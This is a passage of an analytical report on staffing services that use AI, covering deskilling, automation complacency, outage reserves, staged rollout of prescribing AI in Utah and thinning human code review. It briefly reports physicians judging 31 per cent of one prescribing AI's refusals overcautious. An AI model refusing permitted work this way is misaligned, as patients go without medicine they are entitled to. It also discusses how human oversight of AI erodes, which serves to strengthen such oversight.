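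On an ordinary night, one controller could probably cope with the traffic, so software that scheduled staff by expected traffic alone might recommend the same arrangement. Staffing also has to depend on which equipment is working. In Zurich, a rule requiring the second controller to stay at his position whenever the warning system was down would have taken a few hours of one person's time.

### When a conflict-detection aid fails

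Conflict-detection aids project each aircraft's path several minutes ahead and warn the controller if two will come too close. Unlike SMART, they help with the central task of keeping aircraft apart. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested one with experienced controllers in a simulator. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment with an imperfect aid, controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict when they worked without it.

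Rovira and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management* (2010), with 12 fully qualified controllers who each worked four half-hour scenarios. The controllers were faster and more accurate with a reliable aid than without one. They detected only 25 per cent of conflicts when a usually reliable aid failed by missing a conflict, and 50 per cent when it failed by giving a false alarm. These percentages are imprecise because the group was so small. Modern aids may fail less often, but their failures are not necessarily easier to catch, because people tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable (automation complacency).

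These experiments do not show how many controllers a facility needs, because the researchers did not increase each controller's traffic to take advantage of the aid. Suppose an aid lowers workload enough for a manager to raise a controller's limit from 12 aircraft to 15. The number of pairs that could come into conflict rises from 66 to 105. Many of those pairs are far apart and need no attention, but when the aid fails, the controller has up to 59 per cent more pairs to check and is out of practice at checking them. A simulator trial could test this by switching off the aid at the higher traffic level. Until someone runs that trial, the lower workload is a reason to expect safer work at the current traffic level, but it does not justify giving each controller more aircraft.

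In 2019 NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, began testing a system at Heathrow that uses cameras and AI to alert controllers when a landing aircraft has left the runway. When low cloud hid the runways from the tower, the airport had to space out arrivals and lost about a fifth of its landing capacity. The system was meant to recover that capacity, so if it works, controllers will handle more aircraft in bad weather than before.

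Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is more ambitious. Its researchers have built a digital replica of British airspace in which AI agents direct simulated traffic. They aim to run these agents alongside real operations without letting the agents instruct pilots. Such a shadow trial can show how often an agent would have made a worse decision than the controller, at no risk to passengers. But controllers would still be doing all the work themselves, so the trial can't test how well they would catch the agent's mistakes after months of relying on it.

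## Keeping the remaining staff able to take over

An AI system can work well for months and then fail, and the staff working with it have to notice the failure and take over its job. Hollowing out can leave them unable to do this in four ways, and a manager can watch for each one separately.

| What the service loses | How it happens | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Staff rarely do the task without AI | Results fall when the AI is off |
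| Attention | The AI is usually right, so checking seldom finds anything | Reviews get shorter and overrides rarer, though the AI makes as many errors as before |
| New experts | The AI takes the simple cases that beginners learn on | Trainees take longer to qualify, or qualify after fewer cases |
| Reserve | Managers cut posts as the AI takes over work | Nobody is free to come in during an outage |

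### Bainbridge's argument

This problem arose in factories and cockpits long before it reached hospitals. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. But manual skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. Takeovers also tend to happen in unusual situations, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

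A person who takes over also has to know what is happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

If Bainbridge is right, better automation makes the problem worse, because rarer failures give people less practice. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. The damage may also take years to appear, because the first people to supervise a new system learned the job by hand and their successors will not have.

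Bainbridge drew on studies of control rooms and flight decks and did not measure how fast skills fade. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades later, concluded that the problems remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Many of today's reviewers have an advantage over plant operators because they still do part of the work themselves. A call taker who no longer hears about parked cars still handles emergencies all day. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly where the AI does the same task as the person, and the best evidence from such cases comes from colonoscopy.

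### Did AI make colonoscopists worse?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and after AI was introduced. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off by date, so the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, still did some examinations without it. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The confidence interval for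 the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Adjusting for patients' sex and whether they were over 60 barely changed the result, but the additional patients could have had fewer adenomas for reasons that were not recorded.

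The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. Detection was 25.3 per cent, below the doctors' earlier rate without AI, although chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have been around 36 per cent. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it, or something else was lowering detection in every examination.

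Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those centres had earlier had a few lucky months. Luck is a less convincing explanation for a fall at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the decline seems to have mainly affected the detection of less dangerous growths.

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The confidence interval rules out a fall in the odds of detection as large as the one in the Polish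 study. But AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it. The study also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors became worse at finding.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched examinations, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the AI. Over three years, ordinary gains from experience could also have hidden a modest loss of skill.

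A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), interprets the Japanese data less favourably. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp. Nobody randomised the patients, so those examined without AI may have been sicker.

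In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* classed the evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy as an early signal, based only on the Polish study. The Norwegian and Japanese results weaken that evidence and suggest that any effect is more likely to be a lapse in attention than a loss of ability. The Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and did nearly half their examinations without AI, so three months was hardly long enough for them to forget how to find an adenoma. They may instead have looked less carefully when they worked without AI.

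### Why people stop looking

Experiments show more directly how relying on AI affects attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists' fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

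People can also miss something because the AI has not flagged it. In an eye-tracking study summarised in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. Both experiments contained far more errors than a real system would make, so their figures do not predict what happens in a clinic. The pattern still matches the air traffic controllers' results in the simulator.

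More recent AI carries a similar risk, although the evidence is less certain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, listened in and showed the doctors its suggested diagnoses in a randomly chosen set of consultations. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75 per cent of consultations with the suggestions and 62 per cent without them.

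When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for doctors who could not see it. Hard cases can mislead both people and AI, so only the 17-point difference could be due to over-reliance, and it was not statistically significant. The doctors benefited overall, but consultations took 11 per cent longer, so the assistant did not reduce their workload.

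Warning people about AI's faults is not enough to protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given ordinary advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

Attention also suffers when there is little to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. As targets become rare, people may demand more evidence before they call something a target and may give up searching sooner, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Earlier studies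 found the same pattern in radiologists and airport security staff as in novices. Telling people after every case whether they were right can make the problem worse, because they learn nearly every time that there was nothing to find.

This affects some uses of AI much more than others. When AI diverts non-emergency calls from a dispatch centre, emergencies make up a larger share of the calls people answer, so call takers should be less likely to overlook one. But someone who audits the calls the AI handled may listen to hundreds of recordings without finding a mistake. A service should therefore worry most about the attention of staff who check what the AI has cleared.

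Researchers have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. In their own experiments, students missed fewer rare targets when they also saw extra cases with known targets, which is the same idea as planting errors among AI outputs. This helped only when the planted targets resembled the real ones.

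The job itself can also change. Towards the end of their three months, the tutors whom Faas and colleagues studied got a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a way to share interesting ones with each other. They found the work more stimulating and felt less alone. They still could not tell whether their corrections mattered, because the lecturer fed their comments into the AI only once.

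### Beginners and the easy cases

Beginners can gain and lose the most from AI. In Norway, AI raised the detection rate of the seven less experienced doctors from 32 to 39 per cent, and the rate was still 36 per cent after they stopped using it. But their patients were older by then, and after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, these doctors did about as well as they had before using AI, so the AI had helped them find polyps without teaching them to find more on their own.

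Beginners are also the most easily misled, as the mammogram experiment showed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology trainees on written cases. The odds of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, were less than a tenth as high for the more advanced trainees as for the less advanced ones. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable.

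These studies concern beginners who work with AI. Diversion creates a different problem because it removes cases they would have practised on. In the dispatch example, it cuts the easy calls that people answer from 70 an hour to 20. If trainees must handle a set number of easy calls before they move on to emergencies, they will need three and a half times as long. However, easy calls may not be necessary preparation for hard ones, and trainees might learn faster from well-chosen recordings. A centre can find out by tracking how long each intake takes to qualify and how its members perform in their first months alone.

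### When the AI goes down

A team that is too small cannot take over, however skilled its members are. In the dispatch example, calls create 380 minutes of work an hour, and diversion reduces this to 280. If a manager keeps only enough staff for those 280 minutes, an outage pushes utilisation to 136 per cent. The team then falls behind by 100 minutes of work every hour, or about 26 calls. The backlog does not shrink when the AI is working again, because the normal workload already fills everyone's time.

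To avoid this, the centre needs enough staff to satisfy

$$k\,(W - D) \le u\,(C + R)$$

*W* is the work per hour without AI, in minutes, and *D* is the part of it that can safely wait. *C* is the staff time on duty, and *R* is the time reserves can add. *u* is the highest utilisation the centre will accept during an outage. *k* allows for lost practice, so it is 1.1 if staff take 10 per cent longer per call than they did before the centre started using AI.

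The table assumes that the centre accepts 95 per cent utilisation and has no reserves. Its last two columns give the number of easy calls, out of 70 an hour, that would have to wait.

| Staff on duty | Utilisation with AI | Utilisation in an outage | Calls that must wait | Same, if staff are 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just enough for 280 minutes | 100% | 136% | 57 | 70 |
| 6 call takers | 78% | 106% | 19 | 35 |
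| 7 call takers | 67% | 90% | 0 | 9 |
| 8 call takers | 58% | 79% | 0 | 0 |

Seven call takers can handle the full load if they have stayed in practice. If they have lost skill and become 10 per cent slower, the centre needs eight, as many as it had before it bought the AI.

Reserves help only if they arrive in time. If they take half an hour, six call takers will be about three calls behind, but a team with no slack will be 13 behind. The reserves do not all need full training, because the work that comes back is the easy work the AI was doing. Two people qualified only for non-emergency calls could handle those 100 minutes of work an hour, provided they can immediately pass a call to a colleague if it turns out to be an emergency.

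How much work can wait depends on the setting. Staff in a screening programme can read today's mammograms tomorrow, so the programme can manage a short outage with almost no reserve capacity. Air traffic managers can hold aircraft on the ground, but a hospital ward can put off very little. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends that the system shut itself down automatically, which gives people time to work out what went wrong.

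AI can also get worse without stopping work. Bainbridge warned that an automatic system may hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and argued that machines should fail obviously. A dispatch centre could decide in advance that the supervisor will call in reserves if, for example, the share of calls that the AI hands back doubles. With large groups of AI agents, there may not be enough time even for that. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers.

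### What it costs to keep people ready

The most direct way to preserve skill is to switch the AI off regularly. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. A dispatch centre that works without AI for one hour in ten gives up a tenth of the time saved, and it needs seven call takers during that hour. In medicine, switching the AI off may harm patients. Where AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, turning it off one day in ten would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000. Doctors like the experienced Norwegians, whom AI did not help, would miss almost no additional adenomas.

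Unaided days may not be enough, since the Polish doctors had plenty of them. If attention is the problem, doctors should also see how well they do on those days. A hospital should pool the results before drawing conclusions, because a doctor's rate over 100 examinations can easily be 9 percentage points too high or too low by chance. Another option is to show the AI's assessment only after the reviewer has recorded their own, as the safety net in Germany's breast-screening study did. This lets reviewers practise on every case and no patient goes without the AI, but it saves no time on the first look.

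Simulator drills prepare people for events too rare or dangerous to practise on real cases. A two-hour drill every three months would take each person away from work for the equivalent of one eight-hour shift a year. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Drills can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so they should teach general ways of finding out what is wrong. Bainbridge gives no figure for how much practice is enough. A centre can start with quarterly drills and hold them more often if people have slowed down between drills.

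Keeping some routine cases for people gives trainees practice and experienced staff a break between emergencies. If the AI took 40 easy calls an hour instead of 50, trainees would have 30 to learn on instead of 20, and the saving in human time would fall from 26 to 21 per cent. The centre would also have to protect training posts and the hours senior staff spend teaching, since both are easy to cut when the queue is short. The case for these measures comes from reasoning about how people learn, so a centre that adopts them should check that its trainees do qualify sooner.

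A centre has to put limits on staff cuts in writing before it budgets for the savings. A good rule would be to cut no post until the smaller team has worked through a busy hour with the AI off and still met its target for answering calls. The centre should repeat the test whenever the AI starts handling a new type of call. This can be expensive, because keeping one extra call taker on duty around the clock requires about five full-time staff. A centre that cannot afford them could arrange for a neighbouring centre to take its overflow, as long as the neighbour does not depend on the same AI system, which could fail at both centres at once.

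## Introducing the system in stages and measuring whether it helped

A service that has kept enough staff to take over from the AI can also introduce it gradually, and go back a step when something goes wrong. A careful introduction has four stages, and at each later stage people check less of the AI's work before it takes effect.

| Stage | What people do | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
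|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Do all the work without seeing the AI's answers | The AI does at least as well as staff on live cases, including urgent and rare types | Results change after a software or equipment update |
| Full approval | Examine every AI decision before it takes effect | Few serious errors over enough consecutive cases, and reviewing is quicker than doing the work | Serious errors, or approvals too fast to be real |
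| Review after the fact | Examine every decision soon after it takes effect | The serious error rate is almost certainly below a limit set in advance | Severe harm, or corrections that come too late |
| Sampling | Examine a random share, plus all complaints | None needed, since this continues as long as the AI is in use | Errors above the limit, worse outcomes, or an untested new version |

Silent running can expose problems that don't show up in old test data. Researchers at 12 NHS sites used it to discover that they had to reset the threshold on Google's mammogram reader. When the AI and the staff disagree, an expert should decide which answer was right without knowing which came from the AI. Otherwise, every human mistake that the AI avoids will look like an AI error. The silent period is also the time to record how long the work takes and how cases turn out without AI, because nobody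 can collect that baseline later.

Staff may behave differently once they can see the AI's answers, so the next stage is full approval, in which a reviewer must approve each answer. An approval is evidence that the AI was right only if the reviewer examined the case. To check this, reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the AI's answer on, say, one case in five. If they agree with the AI much less often on those cases, they are partly following it on the others.

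### Utah's prescribing pilots

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah for adults with mild to moderate acne. Its AI uses photographs of the patient's face to choose a skin treatment from a preapproved list. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser says it had already tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 (or up to the 500th patient overall, by some accounts), the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

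If the AI makes serious errors at a rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True error rate | Chance of 100 clean cases | Chance of 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Almost none |

A run of 100 clean cases is therefore good evidence against an error rate of 3 per cent but weak evidence against 1 per cent. Requiring 100 clean cases can catch a badly faulty system, and 500 would make even a 1 per cent error rate very unlikely. It would take about 3,000 to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 as confidently as 100 rule out 3 per cent. Thresholds of 100 and 500 may be adequate for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but they would be too low for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed.

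The pilot also has to define what counts as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96 per cent, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no disagreements would be under 2 per cent. Some disagreements will only be about which of two reasonable creams to prescribe, so someone has to sort the disagreements by how much harm they could do.

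The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises these pilots, describes pass marks for another company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. Physicians must agree with more than 98 per cent of the AI's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3 per cent would pass the first test about one time in eight. Even a system with a true rate of 2 per cent would pass the second test only about one time in 200.

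Doctronic, whose AI renews about 190 common medicines in Utah, would have failed Legion's first test because its list includes blood thinners. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share accepted by at least one physician to 97 per cent. Reviewing only disputed cases could raise this share but not lower it. A fairer procedure would also send the second physician a random sample of accepted renewals.

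The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This standard is more realistic than perfect agreement, but it is lenient where physicians often disagree. The reviewers were Doctronic's own, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has physicians approve renewals for the first 250 patients, review every decision for the next 1,000 after it is made, and then check 5 to 10 per cent a month. It lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no pass mark. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that Doctronic will check only 10 per cent of cases in the second phase. If 1 per cent of renewals were wrong, reviewing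 all 1,000 would find about ten errors, while a 10 per cent sample would find about one.

Changes to the system can also make earlier results outdated. Physicians judged 31 per cent of Doctronic's refusals overcautious, and the company says it can tune the AI to approve more. That might help patients, but the physicians' earlier reviews would no longer apply to the system in use. The company could first run the tuned version on the stored cases, then put it through a new, shorter period of full approval.

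The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants for a plan to go back a phase if results worsen or patients come to harm. The plan should name the trigger and the person who can act on it. In April, Utah's medical licensing board, which had heard about the Doctronic pilot only after its launch, demanded that the state suspend it. State officials defended their vetting and later set up a joint working group. If the two sides had agreed on a trigger beforehand, both could have checked whether it had been met.

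A random sample will seldom include rare cases of harm, just as it will seldom include hidden emergencies among diverted calls. The service therefore also has to follow up complaints, pharmacists' queries and patients who end up in hospital.

### A result too good to take at face value

A system can pass all these stages without making anyone better off. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. To show a benefit, a service has to compare its results with what would have happened without the system, and a poor comparison can make the system look much better than it is.

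Khairat, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual nursing implementation and 30-day patient readmissions*, studied nine US hospitals where remote nurses had begun to give patients their discharge instructions by video. They compared 4,662 remote discharges with 4,662 ordinary ones. Patients returned to an emergency department within 30 days after 3.7 per cent of the remote discharges and 13.3 per cent of the ordinary ones. The study did not involve AI, but anyone evaluating AI faces the same risk of being misled.

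For the remote nurse to have caused that gap, one conversation would have had to prevent nearly three-quarters of the returns, even though both groups were meant to get the same review of medicines, follow-up and instructions. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, a quasi-randomised trial, found that a nurse's phone call after discharge cut emergency visits over 30 days by 12 per cent. That call was an extra contact, whereas the video replaced a conversation that patients would have had anyway. Many people also return because their illness gets worse, even if they understood their instructions well.

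Much of the gap more likely comes from how patients entered the remote group. Bedside nurses offered the video to patients who were alert and responsive, and patients could decline. The service ran only from 7 am to 7 pm. A confused patient going home alone at night could therefore appear in the ordinary group but not in the remote one.

Khairat and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching. They estimated each patient's chance of a remote discharge from age, sex, race, insurance, urgency on arrival, a readmission risk score and the type of hospital, then paired each remote discharge with an ordinary one with a similar chance. The two groups were almost identical on everything in the records. But the records did not show how alert patients were, how well they understood medical advice or whether anyone could help them at home.

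The result also depends on whether discharges or patients are compared, because one patient could contribute several discharges. When the researchers kept only each patient's first discharge and matched again, the rates were 4.7 and 7.3 per cent. The gap shrank from 9.6 percentage points to 2.6, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.7. The width of that interval implies only about 1,000 patients in each group. Khairat and colleagues note that the difference is still in the same direction, but a hospital planning on the 9.6-point gap would expect almost four times the benefit found in the first-discharge analysis.

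They also compared whole hospitals before and after the service began. The return rate fell by 1.5 points across all eligible patients, whether or not they saw a remote nurse. Counting all eligible patients avoids bias from which ones accepted the video. To interpret the fall, a buyer needs to know what share of discharges were remote. A share of 57 per cent would fit a benefit of 2.6 points for each patient who used the service. If the share was below 11 per cent, even preventing every return among those patients could not explain the fall, and something else must have improved. The researchers say only that early use was fairly low.

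The study did not show whether the service relieved nurses, because the researchers had no systematic record of how long discharges took. It also could not separate the effect of the video from the effect of having a nurse who handled only discharges. A hospital might do as well by assigning one nurse on the ward to handle only discharges.

### Fairer comparisons

The cleanest test is to assign individual cases at random, as the MASAI trial did with mammograms. This works less well when the same staff handle both groups, because they can learn from the alerts and apply it to cases without them, as Copenhagen's dispatchers may have done. Cluster randomisation avoids most of this problem by assigning whole wards, shifts or hospitals, as in the CONCERN trial.

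Employers that want every site to have the system eventually can stagger the rollout and draw lots for the order. Suppose emergency returns fall from 10 to 8 per cent at a hospital that gets the system in March, and from 10 to 9 per cent over the same months at one still waiting. The estimated effect is one percentage point, because the rest of the fall would probably have happened without the system. Drawing lots matters because managers otherwise tend to start with the keenest or most troubled sites, as Chicago did when it put gunshot sensors in its most violent districts first. A staggered rollout suits outcomes that appear quickly but works poorly for interval cancers, since the waiting sites may have got the system long before the cancers come to light.

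### Why one hospital cannot settle a question about deaths

Suppose a ward warning system lowers deaths from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent of patients, which would be an excellent result. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

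where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. The formula gives about 35,000, and a standard correction for counting whole deaths raises this to about 36,000 per group.

Randomising wards requires more patients, because people on the same ward share nurses and doctors and so tend to have similar outcomes. The sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of patients per ward and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar outcomes are within a ward. With 1,000 patients per ward and an ICC of only 0.001, the required sample doubles to 72,000 patients, or 72 wards, per group. In CONCERN, 37 units per group were enough because the observed difference was about twice as large.

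A single hospital might put 5,000 patients in each group and expect 50 deaths without the system and 40 with it. It would have less than a one in five chance of getting a statistically significant result. To be significant, the observed fall in deaths would have to be at least a third, when the true fall is a fifth, so the hospital would announce an exaggerated benefit. Hospitals need to run a trial together to measure the effect on deaths.

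Review time is much easier to study. If a case takes 6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, about 570 cases per group are enough to detect a saving of one minute. One site can collect that many cases in weeks, though it needs longer to measure later rework.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it would include in the acne pilot |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Patients whose skin improved and patients who had a bad reaction, compared with usual care |
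| Missed urgent cases | Photographs showing a possible skin cancer that the AI did not pass to a clinician |
| Total human time | Review, escalated cases and rework, including clinicians on call |
| Unaided performance | Clinicians' speed and accuracy on cases they handle without the AI |
| Turnover | Clinicians who leave, and how experienced they were |
| Work passed to others | Extra questions and visits for pharmacists and family doctors |

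The employer should start recording these measures before the AI arrives and choose the main one in advance, so that nobody can pick whichever one happens to improve. It can find missed urgent cases by checking whether patients later had a biopsy. Turnover in a small team varies a lot by chance, so managers should also ask people why they left.

The benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement include how quickly patients get their renewal and how often pharmacists ask for a physician, but not how many hours clinicians spend. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September, according to state data relayed in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The other patients may have gone back to their own doctor, seen a Doctronic physician, or gone without their medicine. These outcomes affect clinicians' workload and patients' health differently,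 so the state would need to trace a sample of the uncompleted requests before deciding whether the pilot had relieved clinicians.

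## When the people who check AI are the ones in short supply

An employer that uses AI to write reports or software can produce as much as it is willing to pay for, whereas the number of patients on a ward or callers to a dispatch centre depends on how many people need help. A skilled person still needs time to check each report or piece of software, so the shortage moves from the people who write to the people who check.

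Suppose a team of seven produces safety reports. Each report takes 6 hours to write and 1 hour to check. Six people write, and the seventh is the only one qualified to check their work, so the team finishes 8 reports a day. An AI system then cuts the writing to 15 minutes of human time per report. The six writers can now produce 192 drafts a day, but the checker can still examine only 8 with the same care. To keep up, the checker would have to approve one every two and a half minutes. If all seven people could check, the team would finish about 45 reports a day, so training more checkers would help far more than buying a faster drafting tool.

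These checkers have many of the same problems as nurses and call takers. They tend to miss errors when errors are rare, and they are tempted to review in name only when the queue is long. Their skills may also fade, since people usually learn to judge reports by writing a lot of them.

Some of the differences favour the checkers. A hospital can't easily turn patients away, but an employer can generate fewer drafts and easily replace rejected ones. A fault in a model may also put the same mistake into hundreds of documents, so a checker who finds it once knows what to look for in the rest. The main disadvantage is that the volume of work has no natural limit. If a tool halves the time a check takes, colleagues can use up the time saved that same afternoon by running more AI agents.

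### A software company doubles its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a customer-support software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each of them completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

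| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. By these percentages, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more real reviewing in total. But the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

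A reviewer may read a simple change carefully and approve it without comment because they have nothing to add. But the median length of a change rose from 35 lines to 61, and silent approvals roughly doubled while the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month. One would expect this pattern if reviewers were running out of time.

AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Towards the end of the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes by itself.

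Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. This partly counts against the fear that quality will fall when people check less, because developers would probably have had to undo much more of the unreviewed code if it had been full of serious faults. The company had also replaced some human checking with AI review, which may have caught many of the errors people would have found.

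How often changes are undone is a crude measure of quality, however, because it only captures faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new. But in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. A fault in customer-support software is also much less dangerous than one in software that calculates drug doses, so a medical company should not copy these review rates based on this result.

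An average review rate can hide a few people whose work hardly anyone checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. When a change showed no trace of AI, someone other than the author formally reviewed it about 80 per cent of the time, roughly the same rate as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automated most heavily, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent. Their work was already reviewed less than other people's before they had agents, so AI is not the whole explanation. A company that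 wants to find unchecked work should calculate a review rate for each contributor.

Reviewers also use AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used it to understand a change or guide their review. But 89 per cent also had the new task of checking whether comments posted by an AI were valid. A manager who adds an AI reviewer should therefore count the time people spend judging its comments, including the false alarms.

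### What people do to the work of stronger models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Yale that casts doubt on employers' usual assumption that a person who works on an AI's output will improve it. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, with each task taking about 26 minutes on average. Some had no AI, and the others had one of 13 language models of varying strength. Experienced professionals then graded the work out of 7.

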